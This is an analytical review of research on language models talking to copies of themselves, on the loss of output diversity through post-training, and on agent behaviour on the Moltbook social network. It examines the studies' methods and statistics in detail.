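| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness | celebratory affirmations and cosmic symbols (32%) |
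| Opus 4.6 | whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Haiku 4.5, a small model, most often talked about the conversation itself. The bliss ending disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1, 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

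The topics probably changed less than these figures suggest. Mythos Preview's uncertainty is mostly about its own experience. It typically opens by asking what the other copy is experiencing at that moment and requesting an unrehearsed answer, which a different classifier could easily have filed under consciousness. The 32% for Opus 4.1 is also lower than one would expect from the 2025 description of Opus 4, in which "most" conversations reached cosmic themes, but the later count included only conversations with long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity signs and emoji. Neither problem affects the change in endings, because the endings are easy to tell apart.

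In one conversation that Anthropic published, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was sincere, wrote a sonnet about looking for solid ground, and then tried to stop. The first promised that if another symbol came, it would let that be the last word. The second thanked it, said it was letting this be the last word, and sent a handshake symbol. The first still replied, with a turtle, an image from the sonnet. A conversation like this has narrowed in meaning, but it is clearly different from the gibberish a broken model produces.

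In some conversations, the models began by inventing a small task to do together, but they drifted away from it within a few turns. Anthropic observed a "lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective" in all the models it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) have no section on these conversations, so they don't show whether the endings have kept changing.

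Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who typed only "hi", over and over, which left the model almost nothing to work with except its own earlier replies. Its replies expressed puzzlement for about seven turns. It then settled on a form of entertainment, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and built it up over 50 to 100 turns towards a climax at a round number. After that, the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". When people tried this on earlier models, Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

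Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview stories as all different, which suggests that a model can keep inventing for a long time with almost no input. The stories also ended much as the model's conversations with a copy of itself often do, dwindling to a few symbols, so that ending doesn't require a second model. This is not a proper control for the claim about interaction, because a user who says "hi" a hundred times is unusual and is still giving the model input. But no closer comparison was reported with the 200 conversations.

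In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave single agents a memory and no task. Over 18 runs with six models, some agents set themselves projects, some investigated their own thinking, and some built theories about their own nature. The behavior depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same thing in every run.

### Models from other companies

In February 2026, researchers had models from many companies talk to copies of themselves for 30 turns, starting each model from five open-ended seeds. Most of the larger commercial models ended up in a recognisable pattern that was roughly the same for all five seeds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed systems and wrote ever more elaborate specifications. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, produced an ecstatic word salad of physics terms. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

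GPT-5.2's habit was hard to suppress. When the seed told two copies to talk about climbing, they began normally, became steadily more technical and finally got stuck in a loop. When the researchers forbade system design, mathematics and code, the conversation stayed ordinary for a while, but by turn 22 it contained a complete branching decision procedure. Five seeds per model is a small sample, and all five had the same relaxed tone ("Explore freely"), which may have encouraged the mystical endings of some models' conversations. The climbing seed is some evidence that this tone didn't cause GPT-5.2's habit, because nothing about that seed invites engineering.

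Pairs of different models can escalate too. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* reproduces a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models discuss only their own nature, and nearly every message praises an image from the previous one and then extends it. Sonnet 4 calls Kimi's comparison with a violin exquisite, then says it is captivated by a comparison with the weather. Kimi says it is breathless at the next metaphor and stunned by the one after, and Sonnet 4 soon says it is reeling. Although the imagery changes, they keep saying that their nature is a mystery and that it's good to keep it one.

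As the title indicates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception to this pattern, because it resists letting a conversation become too comfortable. In one example from the February comparison, Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour, "synchroil", to stand for mutual recognition between AIs, and composed a covenant and a ritual in its honour. Sonnet 4.5 then broke off from the game and wrote that they were probably in a loop, but Grok carried on, and the conversation dwindled into silence. This suggests that a model can detect repetition and object to it without finding a new topic.

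Every model in these conversations had been tuned to be an assistant, so the conversations don't show what happens without an assistant's personality. Maiti and colleagues connected two base models, which had no such tuning, and most of the models' conversations still got stuck, whether the seed came from Wikipedia, a news report, a scientific paper, a novel or another model. Some got stuck early and others only near the end. Some of the rest changed subject, at times abruptly, with a block of code or a list of numbers. Maiti and colleagues describe no spiritual stage or goodbyes.

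The set-up made verbatim loops likely, though. Each message was limited to 50 tokens, and each model received only the latest one. Messages broke off mid-sentence, and the other model continued the sentence. If one phrase fills those 50 tokens, the next model has no other text to work from. Two assistants that have the whole conversation in context don't face this limit, so the comparison supports only the modest conclusion that base models also get stuck and that the mystical theme probably comes from something other than the tendency to continue text.

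### Debates with and without a partner of the same kind

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two models debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with no goal beyond the debate itself. One model supported a claim and the other opposed it. The two were either copies of the same model or different models. The main comparisons used seven models, most of them small or inexpensive versions.

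Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for each topic from the embeddings of messages on that topic, to separate how a model talks from what it is talking about. Debates between copies of the same model started in a region common to all the models, then moved towards a region particular to that model. The same happened when both speakers were neutral discussants, and repeated runs of selected debates returned to similar regions.

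Their numerical test for whether the regions are separate is much less convincing. For each model *A*, they compute

$$S(A) = \min_{B\neq A}\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)},$$

where $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final message by *A* and one by *B*, and $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of *A*'s final messages from their own centre $\mu_A$. Every score was above 1, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take this as a sign that each model's region is distinct. But the numerator always breaks down into

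$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2,$$

so the score is above 1 even when the two centres coincide, as long as *B*'s endings vary at all. Two models whose endings had the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below that. This doesn't mean that the regions overlap. The case for separate regions has to rest on the diverging paths and the repeated runs.

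When different models debated, each usually ended between its own region and its partner's. Ko and Geiping measure how far each model moved toward its partner on a scale where 0 means it ended where it does with a copy of itself, and 1 means it ended where its partner does. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27 on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, although the published pairings include only one partner for it.

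Part of this pull would appear even if the models had no influence on each other, because the starting mark varies by chance. Suppose a model's debate with its copy happened to end to one side of its usual spot, by half the distance to the partner's region. If its next debate ends at the usual spot, the formula gives a pull of 0.2, whoever the partner was. Models whose debates end in more variable places will therefore look more easily influenced.

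A simpler measurement avoids this problem. A judge model scored every message for traits such as flattery, agreement and comments about the conversation itself. When models talked to copies of themselves, Haiku made by far the most comments about the conversation, with an average score of 0.33 against 0.12 for the next model, Qwen 3.5. This agrees with Anthropic's finding, from a test with no topic, that Haiku 4.5 tends to make the conversation its subject. Haiku's partners also made more of these comments than they did with their own copies. Flattery spread in the same way from GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite. Models therefore do influence their partners, though not equally.

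Pairing different models doesn't reliably make them converge or keep the conversation varied. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer than when each debated a copy of itself. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the figure was 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were no closer. Some narrowing is expected, since two speakers in one debate respond to the same arguments.

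### Why conversations escalate

Ko and Geiping cite the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal that small biases accumulate as each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If every reply were 10% warmer than the message it answered, warmth would nearly double in seven turns and grow about 17-fold in 30. This explanation fits the contrast between Opus 4's short and long conversations, and the conversation between Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 looks much like the process Alexander describes.

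But pure amplification would strengthen whatever was there at the start, and a cold or hostile opening has no warmth to strengthen. A steady bias would bring warmth to the same level from any start, as in the rewriting chains of Perez and colleagues. Both can produce similar transcripts after a friendly opening, so only an unfriendly one can distinguish them. The audits, in which Opus 4 sometimes went from criminal planning to bliss, favour the steady bias. So do the neutral discussions run by Ko and Geiping, where each model's opinion on a topic settled at its own level instead of growing ever more extreme. The 13% rate in the audits suggests that the bias had less influence than a task, or that the auditor kept interrupting its effect.

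Neither version explains why the bias runs in that particular direction. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose argument Ko and Geiping also summarise, starts from the "assistant", the fictional character that post-training is supposed to create. Developers never define this character fully, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text and its tuning. An assistant is meant to help somebody, but two assistants talking to each other have nobody to help, and their instructions don't cover the situation.

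If nostalgebraist's account is right, giving one of the models a different character should change the ending. The February researchers tested this by asking one copy to play a human user. Grok's conversations then turned to fantasy football, video-game bosses and sausage recipes instead of word salad. Claude in the same role mostly looked for new ways to leave, such as closing the browser tab. The trial was small, but it supports the account better than it supports a theory that exchange alone degrades the text. However, the account is flexible enough to fit nearly any ending after the fact, and it would not have predicted that one company's assistant turns to mysticism and another's to technical specifications.

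Falling entropy, which is sometimes offered as another explanation, accurately describes the last stage of many conversations. Once a context contains little except emoji, another emoji becomes very likely, for the reasons that Xu and colleagues measured in repeated sentences. But falling entropy does not explain how a conversation that began with philosophy reached the emoji, and it does not fit well with Mythos Preview's coherent arguments about stopping. Thirty turns are also too few to establish that a conversation would stay in its final state. In the earlier two-state example, a conversation with a small chance of leaving a topic looked permanently stuck over a similar number of turns.

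Anthropic has offered little theory of its own. In 2026 it wrote that these differences reveal distinct "personalities", but it left open whether they are more than trained habits of style.

### Similar text, different endings

In a closed loop, one company's model designs systems, another's writes ecstatic nonsense, and a third's argues about how to say goodbye. Training text alone probably doesn't determine where these conversations go, because the companies all draw heavily on the public web, though they keep exactly what they train on secret.

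This argument is weaker because each company adds undisclosed material of its own to the training data, and the mixture changes between generations. Later Claude models may have been trained on text about the spiritual bliss attractor, which Anthropic made public in May 2025. A stricter test would hold the original training text constant and vary only the training that follows.

The February comparison came close to doing this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from successive stages of post-training, all starting from the same base model. An early version tuned on example answers repeated safety rules in bullet points. A later one alternated between two identical messages for every seed. Tuning on comparisons between good and bad answers brought back varied topics, and versions from early in reinforcement learning discussed gene editing and the vampire squid. Later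 in reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations were meditative again. With five seeds per version, the details may be due to chance, but it is hard to attribute changes this large to web text that was the same for every version.

Tuning examples are data too, but including them in the explanation that blames the data concedes an important part of the argument. How the conversations end would then depend on a comparatively small set of examples and rewards that the developer chose and can change without finding any new human writing. The bliss ending did disappear within a year, although Anthropic has not said whether it meant to remove it. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, another kind of loop usually replaced it. Many models from different companies also drift towards discussing their own nature and then exchanging long goodbyes, so they may still share a cause, whether it is the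 web text, the role of assistant, or only the requirement to produce another message when neither model has anything left to do.

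## Training text or later tuning as the cause of sameness, 2023–2026

Karpathy's complaint that ChatGPT has only three jokes is about one model answering the same request repeatedly, with no memory of its earlier answers, rather than about models talking to each other. If those answers are already nearly alike, a closed loop starts with little variety, and the exchange of messages may contribute little to its later repetition.

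In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each, at temperature 1 with top-*p* = 0.9. For each model and request, they averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers, which is close to 1 when texts mean much the same. Among the 25 models in their main results, this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

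Different models resembled each other too, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The 1,250 metaphors about time written by the 25 models formed two main groups on a two-dimensional map. Those in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller group compared it to a weaver.

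Jiang and colleagues list the original training data, post-training, memorisation, contamination and generalisation as possible causes, without settling on any of them. They also suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text from each other's models.

### How similar is too similar?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models. They used a language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's group shared with them, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. One metaphor dominated, followed by many rare ones, which corrects the earlier description but doesn't make the models look more inventive. Time was also one of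 the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the 0.8 threshold. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for pairs of answers to the same request, under a sampling rule meant to increase variety. Some excess sameness therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The least similar pairs of models scored 0.71, about the same as answers with different ideas.

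Neither group has comparable human answers, which the tendency claim needs. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and human writers might well choose that comparison most often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid volunteers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

### What tuning removes

Researchers can look for the cause of sameness without human answers by comparing a base model with its tuned versions, which share the same original training text. Robert Kirk and others did this in work first circulated in 2023 and found that tuning with human feedback reduced variety, both among answers to the same request and across answers to different requests.

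Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, the open model whose closed-loop conversations also changed during post-training. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries, stories and contested opinions, and measured variety as the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained along three post-training routes.

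| Route | After imitating example answers | After learning from comparisons of answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length first) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | 93% |

Two other models wrote the examples for the Think route. The Instruct route started from the Think model after it had imitated those examples, then trained it on examples from a wider range of sources, and variety rose from 38% to 62%. Tuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. However, the two routes differ in several other ways, so the experiment does not prove that the wider range of sources caused the increase. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which, by contrast, imitation preserved variety and the comparison stage removed it.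 Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the effect of imitation depends on how broad the examples are.

On story prompts, the Think model's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during tuning, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct words would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

Losing some of the variety was an improvement, because varied mistakes also count as diversity. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following exact instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. Stories have no correct answer, but the tuned models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, and an automated judge still preferred them more than 97% of the time.

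RL-Zero's 93% needs similar caution, because its versions kept their variety partly by changing less. They solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the Think model. All the models had about 7 billion weights, so the percentages may differ for large commercial systems. But *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also identifies post-training as the likely cause of the narrowing, based on experiments with book reviews and computer code.

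### Raters who prefer familiar text

Developers often tune a model by asking people which of two answers is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this narrows the model's output even if everything else works perfectly, because people tend to like familiar text that is easy to process.

They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and raters had judged them equally correct. On average, the raters found the answer with the higher probability under a base model more helpful, and this held for both base models used. This may not be pure bias, since a more predictable answer may also be clearer.

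To see how such a preference narrows a model, let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving the answer *y*. Tuning rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalises it for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The ideal result multiplies $p(y)$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is the answer's real usefulness $u(y)$ plus a bonus for typical text, $\alpha\log p(y)$. Substituting this gives

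$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent γ matters. This exponent is above 1 whenever raters prefer typical text, even slightly. The table uses invented probabilities for four equally good metaphors, with α = 0.3.

| Metaphor for time | Base model | β = 0.3, so γ = 2 | β = 0.1, so γ = 4 |
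|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| thief | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| weaver | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| fire | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Chance that two answers match | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

A mild preference can therefore produce near-uniform answers if the penalty for departing from the base model is weak. This resembles what happens with maximisers in iterated learning, where a slight initial advantage could take over completely. Every metaphor still has a nonzero probability, but someone who asks ten times will probably get almost nothing but river metaphors.

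An exponent of 2 sharpens the probability distribution over whole answers in the same way that a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution over single words. If every answer were one word long, setting the temperature to 2 would undo this exactly. This doesn't work with longer answers, because temperature flattens the distribution for each word separately and lets in unsuitable words.

The Olmo 3 results limit how much this theory can explain. Such a preference would act directly in the comparison stage, which removed only 4 points of variety in the Think route, after imitation had removed 62. In the Instruct route, the comparison stage removed 23 of the 66 points lost. The preference could still have had an indirect effect, since the models that wrote the example answers had been through post-training themselves.

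Developers also use language models in place of human raters. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that these judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. It also reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. If so, any preference a model judge has for predictable text probably comes from its original training, and tuning passes it on to the next model's writing.

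### How much a different request recovers

To reduce sameness, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers at once with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas, but when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for a distribution, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state's name occurs in a public collection of web text.

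*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for all the answers at once works about as well as also asking for their probabilities, or better, so the probabilities may not be the important part. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the valid answers within its first 50 when asked only for answers, and 84% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%.

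A model writing a list reads its own earlier answers, much as it does in a closed loop. In a list, this increases variety, because each item is supposed to differ from the ones before it. Having its own output in the context can therefore make a model less or more likely to repeat itself, depending on what kind of text it appears to be writing.

Rewording a request for a single answer helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés, to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also found that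 simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough. For longer searches, *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that existing methods start to repeat themselves before a user has seen enough results, and proposes a new way of choosing words meant to keep the results distinct.

A new prompt doesn't change the training text, so the model must already have been able to produce any variety the prompt brings out. The training text therefore cannot be why the ordinary answers lacked that variety.

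### What the shared web contributes

The training text is still important in the typicality theory. Tuning raises the peak of the distribution, but the base model determines where that peak is. If companies train base models on much the same web pages, their models will tend to favour the same metaphor, and separate tuning will strengthen that preference in each. That would explain why 25 different models produced river metaphors without any contact with each other.

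Character names in model-written fiction show that this can't be the whole explanation. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Google's Gemma overuses the name Elara and several other models overuse Elias. Such names are among the stock phrases that occur orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text. If models only exaggerated the patterns in human fiction, they should favour the names human writers use most. Elara and Elias look more like accidents of a particular model's training, which then spread if developers train other models on its output.

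Finding out what the web contributes requires a model that was not trained on it. Several groups have trained "vintage" models on old text only. *A Language Model from 1913*, by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), describes a model with 7.24 billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a family of models, Ranke-4B, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie*, by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), describes the largest vintage model its makers knew of in April 2026, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

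Levine and colleagues point out that today's models all learn from the web, either directly or through text written by other models, so it is hard to tell which of their habits come from language in general and which come from the web. They have compared talkie with its twin on language, numeracy, knowledge and coding, but not on how varied the two models' answers are.

The tuning of talkie, a model trained on pre-1931 text, does offer a small piece of evidence that later tuning can make models alike. Its developers took the first round of examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, and wrote no modern conversations for it. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during reinforcement learning, and an earlier, smaller version came out "speaking in listicles", the numbered-list articles common on the web. The modern judge had introduced a modern habit, so companies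 that use similar judges could make their models alike even if their original training text differed.

### Asking an old model for later discoveries

Misra proposes a test of the possibility claim that requires models of this kind. It checks whether a model trained on physics from before 1911 or 1916 can arrive at relativity. Levine and colleagues propose similar tests using the helicopter, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and the photocopying process patented in 1942, but they report no results.

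Researchers gave vintage models, trained on pre-1931 text, a few example programs in Python, a language created decades later, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, and larger models did slightly better. But every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, a model was given a function that shifted letters five places along the alphabet and asked to write its reverse. It did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The resulting program was correct and appeared in no pre-1931 text, but the examples had supplied almost all of it.

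They also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. As expected, this shows that the model's knowledge fades where its training text ends, but a model that fails to predict an event may still be able to work out a theorem.

A rediscovery would be strong evidence against the possibility claim if the answer had not leaked to the model, but leaks are hard to rule out. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because modern introductions and misdated documents got past the filter. The person asking also knows the answer and may give it away in the question, since telling a model which two facts to reconcile is already a good part of the discovery.

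A vintage model's failure to discover general relativity would prove little at present, because these models are weak for reasons unrelated to the dates of their training text. They learn from error-filled scans of old books. In controlled tests, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Vintage models can barely write one line of code, and even a model of the same size trained on today's web would not be expected to make a comparable discovery.

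### How much each cause explains

Post-training is the larger *measured* cause of a single model's repetitiveness. In Olmo 3, it removed an average of 62% to 66% of the base model's variety across all tasks, though some of the lost variety was mistakes. The finite stock of human writing cannot explain this drop, because the base model had learned from the same original text. The Instruct route suggests that developers may recover some variety by changing the tuning examples.

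The training text could still account for a gap in variety between the base model and people. The size of that gap is unknown because Karouzos and colleagues did not include human answers, so we cannot calculate what percentage of the sameness comes from the text and what percentage from tuning. Karouzos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which models score below people on tests of divergent thinking. But these studies used tuned models, so they measure the combined effect of text and tuning. The size of the gap also depends on the task.

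The evidence favours one cause over the other less clearly when it comes to the resemblance *between* models. Training on the same web text, taking example answers from the same sources and using judges with similar tastes would all make models alike, and companies do not disclose enough for outsiders to separate these effects. Researchers could run a cleaner test by tuning Talkie and its twin in the same way and giving them the same open-ended requests. If the answers became alike, tuning would be enough to produce the resemblance, but if each model settled on its own favourites, the training text would matter more.

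## Agent societies and the Moltbook network, 2023–2026

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and often keeps notes that it can read later, so it can act without a person typing each request. This gives it more to work with than two chatbots in conversation, which have only each other's messages.

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and others put 25 agents in a simulated town. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents organised social events, formed relationships and coordinated plans without being explicitly programmed to. But the designers of such simulations give agents goals, memories and a social setting to bring out social behaviour. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026, gave agents much less direction and had a far larger population.

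Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. A person adds an agent by setting it up, usually with a program called OpenClaw, and installing Moltbook's instructions. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook, looks through recent posts and may write something.

### Unanswered comments and copied messages

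*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the network's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Of the comments, 93.5% received no reply. In about 20% of cases where one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first. Studies of longer periods, which count replies differently, put this figure between about 1% and 3%. Most of the activity on Moltbook was therefore not conversation, though agents could still influence each other by reading posts.

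Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. Two of the templates were versions of the same cryptocurrency advertisement. These duplicates are poor evidence that models drift towards the same output, because a model sampling its words at random is very unlikely to write the same advertisement 2,050 times. Scripts or deliberate copying are more likely explanations. Holtz also found phrases repeated back to back thousands of times, but could not tell whether they came from spam or from models stuck in a loop.

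The remaining messages had little wording in common. On average, 4.1% of the distinct words in a pair of unique messages appeared in both. This measures only lexical diversity.

Of the unique messages, 68.1% contained a word from a list about identity and the self. This figure greatly overstates how often agents discussed their own nature, because the list included common words such as "think", "feel", "being" and "mind". The word "consciousness" appeared in about 6% of messages.

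### Does a stable average mean convergence?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, followed Moltbook until 8 February and collected 290,251 posts. They first removed posts that had appeared more than 1,000 times without variation, so their results exclude the network's most repetitive material. They then averaged the embeddings of each day's posts. The daily averages soon became almost identical, but individual posts remained far apart in meaning.

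The stable average is mostly a consequence of large numbers. Suppose that each embedding has length 1 and that two posts chosen at random have an average similarity of *s*. If the mix of posts never changes, the averages for two days with *N* posts each have a similarity of roughly

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/N}.$$

With *s* = 0.1, this is 0.53 for 10 posts a day, 0.92 for 100 and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook had 44 posts on 28 January and about 7,400 two days later, so the daily averages would have become similar even if no agent had read another's post.

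The similarity between individual posts is more informative. It should have risen if the range of posts had been narrowing, but it stayed low. The similarity between each post and its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then levelled off. New phrases also kept appearing and old ones disappearing, but this is weaker evidence, because any large body of text contains many phrases that occur only briefly.

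Li and colleagues then tested whether agents influenced each other. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on, and substituting a random post from the same day gave much the same result. Agents also did not move towards the kinds of posts that had received the most votes. When the researchers shuffled the votes among each agent's posts, they got nearly the same distribution of changes.

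These comparisons make this the best evidence from Moltbook on whether interaction narrows output. It covers only posts, so agents may still have adapted to each other within comment threads. They may also have had little opportunity to change. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found, in a smaller sample covering the first 12 days, that the median account's first and last recorded actions were only 2.48 minutes apart.

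The studies disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have memory. Li and colleagues list it as a platform whose agents do, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that nothing persists between sessions. If nothing persists, a post an agent read yesterday cannot affect what it writes today. The lack of influence would then come from the software, and models that remembered their exchanges might behave differently.

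### Drift away from profiles

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected a month of activity by 148,335 agents and compared what the agents wrote with the interests stated in their profiles. To estimate chance similarity, they paired profiles with other agents' writing and set a threshold that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. Agents' own posts exceeded it 5.83% of the time and their comments 11.03%. The posts therefore matched their authors' profiles only slightly better than strangers' profiles.

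For agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the profile fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Feng and colleagues describe this as drift, but the first-day average was only slightly above the median for random pairs, 0.491.

They also found that 71.0% of the agents they could compare wrote posts less like their profiles after their most popular post than before it. They conclude that votes changed what agents wrote, which Li and colleagues did not find. The results may differ because the studies cover different dates. Short machine-readable commands for creating a digital token made up 57.2% of the posts in MoltNet, and more than half of them appeared on 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end. These commands resemble hardly any agent's profile, so a surge of them would make later posts match profiles less well whether or not agents responded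 to votes. Repeating the test with an arbitrary post in place of the most popular one would help separate these explanations.

### Communities with habits but no subject

Each Moltbook community has a name and usually a topic, so its members might have developed their own way of writing. Feng and colleagues took 189 communities with at least 100 posts and grouped the posts in each by meaning. They then used a language model to judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a recognisable convention. In 68.8% of communities, at least one group's posts followed one.

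Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a longer period, from 27 January to 9 March, and found that most communities had no clear subject. They sorted posts into 13 topics, and nearly all 13 appeared in 92.5% of the 863 communities with enough posts. Posts in the chess community covered many other subjects but not chess. AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of communities, including the one for philosophy.

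Both findings can be true because the communities in MoltNet had between four and five groups of posts on average, and a community counted as having a convention if just one group had one. A community can have a familiar type of post, such as a token command, while the rest of its posts cover many subjects. The ten most typical posts in a group are also the most likely to look alike.

In a typical community, the most common topic had a 23% share, compared with the 7.7% it would have if all topics were equally common. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore overstate the balance when they describe the topics as occurring in roughly equal proportions. The communities resembled each other and leaned towards AI, but each had a fairly mixed range of topics. Neither study shows that range narrowing over time.

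The few longer exchanges contained some repetition. A program trained to recognise arguments found that 64.6% of the comments it examined did not support, dispute or rephrase the message they answered. Rephrasing became more common further down a chain of replies, but made up only 1.3% of all the relations the program found.

### What people contributed

Moltbook's operators gave every agent the same instructions and kept changing them, so the network was never a closed loop. On 8 February, they limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of actions in that period fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, they redesigned the checklist, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared only the periods before and after each change, so other events may have contributed, but the drop for new agents closely matches the new limits.

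Shared instructions can make agents behave alike even when they don't influence each other. Holtz noticed that about 9% of messages contained the phrase "my human" and took it for a cultural norm that had emerged on the platform. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced the phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with. The instructions also suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent, which would explain some of the talk about identity.

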